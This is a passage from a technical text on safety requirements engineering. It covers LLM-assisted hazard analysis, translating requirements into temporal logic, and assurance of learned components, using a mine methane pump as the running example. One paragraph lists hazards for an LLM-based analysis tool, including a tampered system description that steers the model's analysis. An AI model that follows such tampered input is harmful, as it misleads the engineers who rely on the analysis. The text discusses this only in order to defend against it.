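A reviewer can see and delete an impossible hazard that a model proposes, but has no entry to check when the model omits a real one. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) measured errors in the scenarios that models proposed and found that only 19% to 37% were valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better. Measuring omissions would require a complete list of hazards for comparison, and according to *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), no structured data set of STPA results exists.

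Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe an STPA tool that leaves less of the structure to the model:

1. An engineer writes a short description of the system and its possible commands.
2. The model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure.
3. Ordinary code creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action.
4. The model fills each slot with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies, then writes a constraint for each action.
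5. Eight automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording, unverified standards and missing links. While errors remain, the tool will not produce a PDF or email the report unless the engineer records a reason.

The model therefore can't skip a kind of unsafe action, but the slots cover only the controllers and commands in the control structure. If the model left out the mine's supervisor, the table would have no slots for the evacuation order but would still look complete. Differences between models suggest that this limit matters. On three conventional systems (an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 unsafe actions per system and GPT-4o 45. Without an expert list for comparison, it is unclear how many of them were right or what both models had missed.

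In one run, DeepSeek-V3's replies were cut off in eight slots, and the tool recorded these as "not applicable". The log shows the cut-offs, but someone reading only the table could mistake a failed reply for a judgement that there was no hazard.

Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. The controllers in this analysis include the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer on call. The hazards include an unrecorded model call, instructions that change between runs, a report that is issued with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. They derived eight constraints on the tool and linked each one to the code that enforces it.

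The tool was run on its own description to test whether models could find these constraints. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered three. However, the models' instructions already contained the eight constraints, and coverage was scored by keyword search. Without those instructions, which is a better test of discovery, the GPT-4o pair covered six constraints in one run and an average of 4.7 over three runs, so the models could find many of the constraints without being told them.

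Instructions specific to STPA raised the tool's average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 on 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The team wrote the scoring rules, and no practising safety engineers have independently scored the results.

### From English to formal analysis

Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, propose a pipeline called REACT, short for Requirements Engineering with AI for Consistency and Testing. It has five stages:

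1. **Author.** A language model rewrites an English requirement as structured sentences, often producing several because the original has several possible meanings.
2. **Validate.** A formal comparison finds traces on which the candidates disagree. The engineer accepts or rejects each trace, which eliminates the candidates that give the wrong answer.
3. **Formalize.** FRET or a similar tool translates the remaining sentence into temporal logic.
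4. **Analyze.** Automated analysis looks for conflicts across the whole set of requirements.
5. **Generate Test Cases.** The pipeline produces tests from the formulas and links each test to its requirement.

One example is a requirement that a NASA rover, once on a path, "shall continue to move" and reach a traffic cone. This could forbid any pause, or require only that the rover eventually reaches the cone. A trace in which the rover pauses and then reaches the cone would satisfy only the second meaning, so the engineer would only have to decide whether the pause is acceptable.

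Mavridou and colleagues present REACT as an idea and give no accuracy figures. Its main weakness is that the traces can show only where the candidates differ. If no candidate for the methane stop accounts for a silent sensor, the candidates will not differ on that case, and the engineer will never see a trace that includes it.

*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) automates the comparison further. It converts each candidate formula into an automaton, a kind of state machine that accepts some traces and rejects others. It then searches for traces that one candidate accepts and all the others reject, or the reverse. Language models judge these traces, and the system returns the verdicts so that the candidates can be revised. This saves the engineer time but makes the check less independent, because in the experiments the model Kimi K2.5 wrote half of the candidates and also judged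 the traces.

### One sentence, three formulas

Consider the requirement "the pump shall stop when methane is high". Let High mean a reading of 1.1% or more, and let Off mean that the motor output is off. A translator could reasonably produce any of these:

- Eventual stop: G (High → F Off)
- Immediate stop: G (High → Off)
- Stop within two seconds: G (High → F≤2 Off)

Without a number, F means "now or at some later moment", with no deadline. All three formulas are grammatical, so a parser would accept each of them. This illustrative trace tells them apart:

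| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reading (%) | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Motor output | On | On | On | On | On | On | Off |

The immediate version fails at second 1, when the reading reaches 1.1% and the output is still on. The two-second version fails at second 3. The eventual version never fails, because the output eventually goes off. If the tool reports only whether the whole trace passes, the engineer needs a second trace to tell the immediate and two-second versions apart. A trace in which the output goes off at second 3 passes under the two-second version but fails under the immediate one.

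The eventual version is dangerous. With the worst sensor error and lag, the true methane concentration is already 1.4% at second 1, and it reaches 1.52% by the time the contactor opens at second 7. Under the immediate version, a correctly built controller could fail the test because processing takes up to a second.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an aerospace requirement that called for a heading adjustment "as soon as possible", but whose translation required only that the adjustment happen eventually. The engineers changed the translation to require it at the next step. Writing requirements in structured English does not necessarily prevent this mistake. FRETish, one such language, has a field for timing, but *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) lists it as optional.

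The operators of ordinary linear temporal logic put steps in order, but *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that they do not by themselves give durations in seconds. Two seconds is two steps for a controller that runs once a second, but 15 complete steps for one that runs every 128 milliseconds, like the controller in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026). The 128-millisecond interval appears in the description of when the software runs, so a language model that receives only the requirement has to guess it.

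### How accurate the translations are

Grammar is a poor guide to accuracy. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a small model, Mistral-7B, with the full set of aids produced valid syntax 92.8% of the time but the right meaning only 38.5% of the time. Evaluations therefore need a reference answer or a human judge. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, used their own translations as a guide and judged 450 formulas by hand. The main results from three evaluations are:

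| Evaluation | Model and method | Requirements | Judged against | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o, simple instruction | 112 from two aerospace systems | Reference formulas | 43.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o with Req2LTL | Same 112 | Same formulas | 88.4% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT 5.2, two examples | 15 from seven software specifications | Human judgement | 83% |
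| Newcomb and Ochoa | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, two examples | Same 15 | Human judgement | 81% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Claude Opus 4.5, two examples | Same 15 | Human judgement | 75% |
| Saha and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, five examples, averaged | 84 short robot instructions | Logical equivalence to reference formulas | 93.4% |
| Saha and colleagues | The same two models with NeuroSTAR | Same 84 | Same formulas | 96.4% |

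The rows are not a ranking of the models, because the requirements differ from row to row. Newer models have appeared since these tests, so the scores do not show the best that current models can do.

How a model is used can matter as much as which model is used. GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the basic facts in the aerospace requirements but often combined them wrongly. In Req2LTL, the model instead breaks each requirement into a tree of conditions and relations, and fixed rules turn the tree into a formula. Engineers could inspect the tree as a diagram and corrected all 13 remaining errors within ten minutes.

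A reference answer can be debatable. One aerospace requirement states that in a certain mode the output "will be set" to one of four calculations. GPT-4o's version required the output to be set immediately, and Ma and colleagues marked it wrong because their reference allowed it to be set eventually. Their reading may be right for a navigation computer, but requiring an immediate response would be safer for the methane stop.

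Saha and colleagues found worse problems in the data sets researchers had been using. In one, 76 of the 100 test items also appeared in the training examples. They removed duplicates, wrong references and sentences with more than one plausible meaning. Removing ambiguous sentences makes the scores more trustworthy, but the tests then omit a difficulty that real projects face. The remaining robot instructions were also short. The original set averaged nine words per instruction, while the sections of Virginia's driving law that the team tried next averaged 273.

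There were no reference formulas for the driving law, so the team generated one violating trace from each formula and asked human raters whether it broke the law. The raters agreed that it did for 89 of 106 sections (84%). One correct trace does not show that the whole formula is right, so 84% is an upper bound on the share of correct formulas.

Exceptions caused some of the most persistent errors in Newcomb and Ochoa's test. One requirement permitted manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the translations were right. Many of the wrong ones permitted override when neither condition held but did not forbid it otherwise. For the pump, the same mistake would turn "the operator may start the pump except when methane is high" into

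G (Order ∧ ¬High → On)

This formula does not constrain the pump when methane is high, so a pump that starts in high methane satisfies it. It omits G (High → Off). A trace with high methane and an operator's order would expose the omission.

### Explaining a counterexample

Newcomb and Ochoa also asked the models to explain each formula in a paragraph or two. They found the explanations particularly helpful for difficult translations, but they also recommend a tool that draws the formula as a timeline, because a written explanation may not be enough for someone new to temporal logic. They did not score the explanations for accuracy.

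Explaining a counterexample is a similar task, but here the engineer can test the explanation. In the pump's four-rule draft, the model checker found a case where the pump runs at a gas reading of exactly 1.1% after an operator's order. A language model might explain that the gas rule covers only readings above 1.1%. If the engineer changes the rule to "1.1% or more" and repeats the checks, the tool reports a conflict between the gas rule and the operator's order. The explanation is true but incomplete, because the draft also fails to give the gas limit priority over the order.

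### Reliance and responsibility

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that language models should help to produce specifications but should not be trusted to validate them. They want specifications to be checked for syntax, types and satisfiability, traced to the system's requirements, and compared with the system's actual behaviour. Engineers would remain responsible for the result. It is harder to say how much assurance their approval provides, because a fluent draft may make them less critical.

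Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that a draft can make reviewers worse at finding what it omits. In Siddique's illustration, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the safety problems and a model finds 65%. When the engineer reviews the model's draft, four factors reduce the engineer's ability to find the rest:

- The draft narrows the kinds of problem the engineer considers (0.8).
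- Checking the draft leaves 30% of the effort for an independent search (0.3).
- The engineer discards some findings because the model did not make them (0.7).
- Managers shorten the schedule (0.6).

The engineer then finds 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 8.6%, of what the model missed. Together they find 65% + 35% × 0.086 = 68%, which is less than the engineer finds alone. By the same formula, the model would have to find about 84% by itself for the two together to match the engineer alone. Siddique gives 74%, which does not follow from the formula.

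Siddique assumed these factors and did not measure them, so the 68% is not evidence that reviewers perform this badly. The paper cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. That makes the concern credible, but those tasks were not hazard analyses.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works on using language models for the written arguments that a system is safe, and concluded that none had shown the idea to be effective. They note that supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, and that nobody knows how well people do it. In their view, most of the effort is in the thinking, so automating the typing may save little. They also suggest comparing the models with cheaper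 aids, such as checklists.

Supporters reply that people working alone miss things too. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* argues that a model can reduce engineers' workload and get around their confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits their existing beliefs. The A-7 reviewers did miss cases, but an ordinary table checker found them without a language model. *Culture Clashes* treats both over-reliance on language models and unwarranted rejection of them as risks.

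The case for using a model is strongest for translation, where formalisation takes a lot of work and traces can expose a wrong formula, and weaker for drafting a first list of hazards. The mine's engineers could write their own list before seeing the model's, then ask the model what they had missed. Siddique's formula gives 90% for this order of work, compared with 85% for the engineers alone, but it assumes that they lose none of their original findings, so it could never give less than 85%. The engineers should also record who or what proposed each hazard and who approved it. Otherwise, as Siddique points out, a table that people worked out carefully can look the same as one they merely accepted.

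## Requirements for components that learn from data

The formulas in the pump's specification all depend on a methane reading. Suppose the mine can't keep a sensor beside the motor because dust clogs it and water reaches it, so its engineers train a program to estimate the methane there from gas sensors and airflow meters further away. This estimator is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from handwritten rules. In training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match a large set of examples.

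### What breaks

The requirement that the motor be off before methane reaches 1.5% still applies when a component learns from data. But nobody can write the software specification, because nobody can state which combinations of distant readings mean that a pocket of gas has formed at the motor. Nor can anyone write a rule that picks out the images containing a pedestrian. One frame of high-definition video consists of more than six million numbers, so the possible inputs can't be listed in a table and checked for missing rows.

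Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that a learned component will sometimes be wrong, so it will fail any requirement that allows no errors. The specification has to define the inputs the component must handle and how well it must perform on them. This weakens the satisfaction argument, which can show only that the requirement holds often enough under stated conditions.

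Testing is also weaker for learned components. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on values near a limit, such as readings of 1.09% and 1.10%, because they can predict what the program does between limits. Adelard warns that learned components can fail far from any boundary a tester would think of. A program trained to find anomalies in medical scans could also learn to recognise the hospital's name on the image instead of the anomalies, if most of the positive examples came from one hospital.

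*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and what they write down. Developers often treat the requirements as implicit in the data. This is convenient for common situations but unsuitable for dangerous ones, which are rare in the data. Engineers therefore specify the operating domain, performance, robustness and the data themselves in place of an explicit rule for the component's behaviour.

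None of these can supply information that the inputs lack. The condition that Patcas and colleagues proved for sensors also applies to the estimator, so the mine's engineers should first check that the distant readings differ between safe and dangerous concentrations at the motor. If the readings don't differ, collecting more data will not help.

### The operating domain

The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which a learned component is required to work. For example, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a domain for a component that finds stop signs in a car's video. It has four levels each of rain and fog, four settings for the angle of glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones.

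The definition of the domain also needs to include how often each operating condition occurs. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimator misses 1 leak in 1,000 when all the mine's fans are running and 1 in 10 when a fan has stopped. If a fan is off during 1% of leaks, the estimator misses about 0.2% of leaks overall. If a fan is off during 10% of leaks, it misses about 1.1%, even though the component is identical.

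A requirement for the estimator might read: "The estimator shall meet its performance requirements with the fans, doors and tunnels as shown on the approved ventilation plan." The specification must also define a response to conditions outside this domain. The pump controller already has one, since it can treat methane as unknown and stop the motor. However, a working mine keeps extending its tunnels, so normal operation will take it outside the domain.

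### Performance

Hawkins and colleagues start from the requirement that when a self-driving car is 50 metres from a crossing, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. They turn this into measurable requirements, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locating features to within 5 pixels.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure for rare events. The illustrative mine averages 0.5 dangerous leaks a year. If each lasts an hour, an estimator that always reports clean air is right more than 99.99% of the time and misses every leak. Two other measures distinguish missed events from false alarms. Recall is the share of real events that the component detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. For the pump, low recall could lead to an explosion and low precision to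 a flood.

The size and direction of an error also matter. Hawkins and colleagues note that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph. An average error of 0.1 percentage points would not work as a requirement for the estimator, because the threshold calculation depends on a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true value during a leak. If that limit were 0.3 points instead of the sensor's 0.1 and the lag stayed the same, the highest safe threshold would drop from 1.14% to 0.94%.

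Many learned components also output a confidence score. Adelard finds little evidence that such scores match the probability that the output is correct, and advises against relying on them in operation.

### Requirements set by human performance

When a component takes over a person's task, engineers can base its required performance on how well people do that task. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that sorts patients with retinal disease by urgency. The model and eight specialists sorted the same cases. The model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one of the specialists did so 20 times. A requirement could then be: "On the agreed test cases, the component shall class no more urgent cases as routine than the median specialist does."

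Human performance can also define the range of conditions a component must handle. Paterson and colleagues want their component to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent driver. A related method requires a vision component to cope with any change to an image that does not affect how well people see it.

The comparison has to cover each dangerous kind of error, since a model can perform better than the specialists on average and still miss more of the urgent cases. Specialists also vary, so the choice of specialist changes the requirement. The method doesn't work for the mine, because methane has no smell and nobody can sense it at the motor. The natural standard there is the conventional sensor that the estimator replaces.

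### Robustness

A robust component keeps working when its inputs differ somewhat from the training examples. Paterson and colleagues require the stop-sign detector to reach the same score under every condition in its domain. An equivalent requirement for the estimator would be "The estimator shall meet its performance requirements when any one distant sensor is missing or has drifted by up to 0.1 percentage points."

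The input changes that a component must tolerate have to correspond to real-world conditions. Mathematical tools can prove that a network's output for a particular image stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user can learn little from this about how the network will perform in rain. A better approach is to model fog of adjustable strength and increase it until the component fails its requirement. In Paterson and colleagues' illustrative plot, the component fails at a strength of 0.5, and the engineers would still have to work out whether the roads ever get fog that thick.

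Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that poor robustness is a sign of an inadequate operating domain. On this view, abnormal inputs belong in the domain from the start and count towards the same failure rate as normal ones. This is simpler, but rare faults then have little effect on the average failure rate, so the mine would do better to keep a separate requirement for a missing sensor.

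### Requirements on the data

Because the data partly replace the specification, they need requirements of their own. Hawkins and colleagues use four headings, and Paterson and colleagues give examples for road signs:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Relevance | All signs in the images shall be ones found on UK roads |
| Completeness | The samples shall cover every viable combination of conditions in the domain |
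| Accuracy | The box drawn round a stop sign shall contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it |
| Balance | The data shall contain equal numbers of each sign in the Highway Code |

In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the images come from Germany, so someone has to remove the signs that the UK does not use. Few of the images show heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. Gaps like these can be hard to notice from a model's overall score. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose reported results were impressive, although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male.

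Making data balanced conflicts with making them realistic. Adelard notes that data with the same mix of events as real operation give more confidence that test results will carry over, but contain few unusual events. A year of records from the mine may contain no leaks, so the training data need extra examples of them. Test data also often over-represent hard cases, because the testers are trying to make the component fail. The raw failure rate in such a test is therefore not the failure rate in the mine. To estimate the mine's rate, the engineers have to weight the results for each kind of leak by how often it occurs there.

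Hawkins and colleagues also require the final test data to stay hidden from the developers. Otherwise the developers can train the model to handle the particular cases it failed, without correcting the general weakness behind them.

### Requirements on labelling

A label is the answer that training and testing treat as correct, such as a box around each pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which one model's errors fell by 30% when three retinal specialists decided its labels by discussing each case instead of voting on it.

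Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose two documents for controlling this work. In the first, the developers and the labelling company agree on the purpose of the data, the categories, the legal limits and the quality checks. The second contains individual rules in a form borrowed partly from EARS: when something appears, in a given context, the annotator shall take a given action. Their examples for an emergency braking system include these:

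- When an object appears only as a reflection, ignore it, because it could make the car brake for nothing.
- When something hides part of a pedestrian, draw the box round the estimated full body, down to the feet, because the software needs them to predict the person's path.
- When a person is in a wheelchair, add a wheelchair label to "rider", because most riders move faster.

Two careful annotators could easily disagree on all three. The reason given for each rule helps them with cases the rules do not mention.

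The same example requires the labels to include more than 99% of road users, and auditors check 10% of each weekly batch of 1,000 frames. If each of the 100 audited frames showed one road user, an audit that found no omissions would give 95% confidence only that the labels include at least 97% of road users. Showing 99% with the same confidence would take 299 independent checks with no omissions. If the labels omit 1% of pedestrians, a test that relies on them cannot show that a component misses only 0.1%.

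Peng and colleagues compared their documents with a list of 18 known types of labelling error and found that the documents addressed at least one cause of each. The first document covered 29 of the 44 causes and the second 18, which suggests that many errors start with poor agreement rather than careless work. But the researchers were assessing their own method, and only on paper. They have not yet measured its effect on real labelling, and they acknowledge that it cannot prevent tiredness.

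The mine's labels would be true methane concentrations at the motor. To get them, the engineers would have to keep a reference sensor there while collecting data, despite the dust and water. If that sensor can be wrong by 0.1 points, they cannot show that the estimator is more accurate than that.

### From a safety target to a detection rate

Pai's aviation method derives the performance requirement from the safety target. The example is a camera system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a No Entry sign. It works as follows:

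1. An earlier safety assessment allows a probability of 0.0004 per flight for missed signs. Halving this, because a flight encounters two such signs on average, leaves 0.0002 per taxi operation, or 1 in 5,000.
2. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available for a warning. The software confirms a sign if the neural network detects it in at least 6 of them, so 7 misses defeat it.
3. Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign altogether is the sum of C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ for *i* from 7 to 12, where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12.
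4. A *p* of 0.124 just meets the target. Pai requires 0.1, which gives about 0.00005, a quarter of what the target allows.
5. The network must therefore have a recall of at least 0.9 on test images.

A target of 1 in 5,000 thus becomes a requirement to be right nine times out of ten, which is much easier to achieve and test. The result is sensitive to *p*, though. If *p* were 0.2, the system would miss about 0.4% of signs, nearly 20 times the target.

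Pai also calculates how many test images are needed. Let ε be the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true miss rates, and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Then the number of independent images must be at least

ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. This gives 26,393 images. Halving ε would quadruple the number.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent from image to image. Consecutive images of the same sign are nearly identical, and a fixed network produces the same output for the same image. Suppose the network misses dirty signs in all 12 images and finds clean signs every time. If one sign in ten is dirty, recall is 0.9 and the network passes, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

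Pai accepts that the images are not independent and assumes independence only to set the requirements. Testers must then check every requirement, including the original limit of 0.0002, on realistic sequences. This defence is reasonable, but it means a recall of 0.9 is not evidence that the system is safe. Testing the original limit directly with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent encounters with signs, with no misses.

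The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai plans to add. Until they are included, an engineer could meet the target by confirming a sign after a single detection, and the pilots would soon learn to ignore the warnings because so many would be false.

### How AMLAS connects the requirements

The AMLAS process, developed at the University of York, links all these requirements in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It has six stages, shown here with Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign detector:

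1. **Scope.** Engineers give the component its share of the system's safety requirements. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a false one in less than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. **Component requirements.** They translate these into measures of the model's output, here a mean average precision of at least 0.90 throughout the operating domain. This score combines detection, false alarms and the fit of the boxes.
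3. **Data.** They write requirements for the data, then collect and check the data against them.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several models, record their decisions and choose one that passes their internal tests.
5. **Verification.** Testers who are independent of the developers try the model on the hidden data.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the vehicle and check that the original safety requirements still hold.

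Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, with claims, assumptions and places for evidence. If a stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. For example, if the detector fails in bright sunlight, the team may need more sunny images or a different requirement. The process has 34 evidence documents, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency brake.

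Engineers using the templates must justify each translation, and the step from the first stage to the second shows why. Mean average precision is averaged over many confidence thresholds, but the car will use only one. A score of 0.90 therefore doesn't determine whether the detector finds 95% of nearby signs at that threshold. Paterson and colleagues do require engineers to show that the score is high enough to meet all three original requirements. Testing those three directly as well would be simpler.

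Problems can also go unnoticed in the first stage. At 30 frames a second, a false-report rate of just under 1% allows the detector to report a nonexistent stop sign about every three seconds on average. This is acceptable only if later software waits for several frames to agree, and if the detector does not mistake the same billboard for a stop sign in all of them. AMLAS covers the learned component and assumes the requirements allocated to it are correct, so the rest of the system's safety case has to establish that they are.

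### Learning from failures: the REAL study

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from failures. Its framework, REAL, treats a failure as evidence that the specification, the requirement or an assumption about the environment is wrong. REAL searches for failures in simulation, discards those outside the operating domain, groups the rest into obstacles of the kind van Lamsweerde and Letier described, and then determines what to change.

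They tried it on a simulated car with two parts: a neural network, YOLOv5, that detects pedestrians, and ordinary software that brakes when it does. The network had learned from COCO, a general collection of labelled images. A program generated scenes from a grammar of pedestrians, surroundings and behaviour. In five sets of experiments, the researchers varied one group of conditions at a time:

| Conditions varied | Runs | Main failure |
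|---|---|---|
| Mixed scenes | 25 | Unreliable detection of adults and children |
| Adult or child | Not stated | The car consistently failed to detect children confidently enough to brake |
| Distance and direction | 15 for each of four settings and each type of pedestrian | Failures at short distance |
| Brightness of clothing | 15 for each type of pedestrian | Late braking for an adult in bright clothes; children still unreliable |
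| 50% fog | 5 for each type of pedestrian | Children always missed, adults sometimes detected late |

The researchers then tried five repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger network | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but late braking at short distance continued |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Child collisions fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
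| Further training on 50 labelled failures | Little change |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Child collisions fell from 100% to 8%, or 2 of 25 runs; the car stopped for every adult in the clothing tests |
| Clearer requirements for visibility, delay and confidence | No separate measurement |

The study clearly shows that a system can meet a general detection requirement while failing completely for one group of people, and that searching by condition reveals the failure. The repairs are harder to interpret. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger network's late braking to its slower processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. But a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so something else probably contributed.

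The 1,000 extra examples came from the same simulator as the tests, so the network may have learned what children look like in that simulator, which would help less on a real road. There were also few test runs. With 2 collisions in 25 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 26%, and with five successes in five runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

Bennaceur and colleagues conclude that the car needed coordinated changes to data, software and requirements. Their results only partly support this, because the extra data alone ended the child collisions in the tested scenes. Cautious braking helped with clothing, but it relies on the confidence scores that Adelard distrusts. The study also does not report how often it made the car brake unnecessarily. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare REAL with another process or involve real stakeholders.

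Changing the requirements or the domain also needs care. Excluding fog from the domain would put every failure in fog outside the specification, but children would still cross the road in fog. An exclusion improves safety only if something keeps the car from driving itself in the excluded conditions.

### The mine's estimator

The methane stop may fail on at most 2 in 1,000 demands, the illustrative target derived from the tolerable rate of explosions. If the engineers allot half of these failures to the estimator and half to the controller and contactor, the estimator may miss at most 1 event in 1,000. An event is a leak that brings methane at the motor to the limit while the pump is running. The estimator misses an event if its estimate does not reach the shutoff threshold early enough for the motor to stop in time.

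Reaching 95% confidence requires about 3,000 independent events without a miss, by the same calculation as for the software's simulated tests. One mine with 0.5 events a year would take 6,000 years to produce them.

All the readings from one leak count as a single test of the estimator, because they share one place and one pattern of airflow. A leak that lasts an hour produces 3,600 readings at one per second, which is more than 3,000, but the engineers learn about only one leak. If the estimator can't detect gas gathering behind a closed door, it will probably get all 3,600 wrong, and if the leak is in an easy place, it will get them all right.

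A standard formula from survey statistics shows how quickly the apparent evidence shrinks. If *m* readings come from one event and the correlation between their errors is *r*, they are worth about

*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent readings. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,600 readings are worth 10. At 0.5 they are worth 2. Even those would be evidence about the error in a single reading, while the target concerns whole leaks.

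Adelard recommends complete revalidation after any change to the training, because even the order of the data can alter the result. Recordings of old leaks can be replayed through the retrained estimator, which is an advantage over testing a physical device. But those recordings no longer provide an independent test if the developers have studied the leaks that the old model missed.

Simulation is the quickest option. At 10 minutes per leak, a simulator could run 3,000 leaks in about three weeks. The result would apply to the simulated mine, and Adelard cautions that even detailed simulations contain simplifications whose effect on a learned model is hard to predict. The engineers could check the simulator by releasing a harmless tracer gas at several places in the real mine and comparing its spread with the simulator's prediction. If they train and test the estimator on the same simulator,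 they should not treat the score as evidence about the real mine.

Pooling data across 600 mines with the same rate of leaks would provide 3,000 events in ten years. However, an estimator depends on the layout of tunnels and fans, so a leak in one mine may be weak evidence about another. Pooling works better if the mines all use the same trained model and its inputs include the layout. Even then, several leaks from one badly ventilated mine are not fully independent.

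**A conventional sensor** reduces what the engineers have to prove. Hawkins and colleagues note that a backup which does not use machine learning can lower the burden on the learned part. Suppose the engineers find somewhere near the motor where an ordinary methane sensor can survive, and let either the sensor or the estimator stop the pump. If the two fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, and the product has to be at most 0.001:

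| Sensor misses | Estimator may miss | Events needed without a miss | Years in one mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 6,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 58 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Any number | None | None |

These figures are again illustrative. In the third row, the engineers could plausibly collect 29 events from a few similar mines, or support the claim with a simulator checked against real leaks. In the last row, the sensor alone meets the target, so the estimator can serve as an early warning without any claim about its reliability.

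Multiplying the two devices' miss probabilities is wrong if both can miss a leak for the same reason. Gas that collects under the roof might reach neither the nearby sensor nor the distant ones, and an estimator that uses the nearby sensor's reading as an input would be affected by that sensor's faults. If either device can stop the pump, the estimator's false alarms also add to the sensor's, so the specification needs to limit the estimator's false alarms even when it doesn't need to limit its misses.

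## Requirements for learned controllers and AI agents

The methane estimator only supplies a number, and handwritten rules still determine how the pump responds. Suppose the mine replaces those rules with a scheduler that learns when to pump. The engineers then supply a model of the environment, any constraints, and an objective that scores the results, instead of writing rules such as "start at the high mark". An algorithm searches for the behaviour with the best score.

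One way to search is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its behaviour to increase rewards or reduce penalties. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to each situation. The requirements stay the same. For example, the motor must still be off before methane reaches 1.5%. But a mistake that used to be in a table row may now be in the simulator's model of a leak or in the ratio between two penalties, where a shift supervisor is unlikely to find it.

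### From rules to costs in ACAS X

TCAS II, the aircraft collision-warning system whose formal specification pilots helped to review, follows written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS II chooses an instruction. The system projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity. If they will pass too close, it calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then issues the mildest instruction in that direction that achieves the required separation.

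By one estimate, TCAS reduces the risk of a collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and their pilots follow its instructions. But The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports FAA figures that only 65% of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend. TCAS's rules also cause many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and it is hard to predict how changing a rule will affect the risk of a collision.

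The planned successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Its designers, who include some of the review's authors, model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- **States.** For vertical instructions, these combine the difference in altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.
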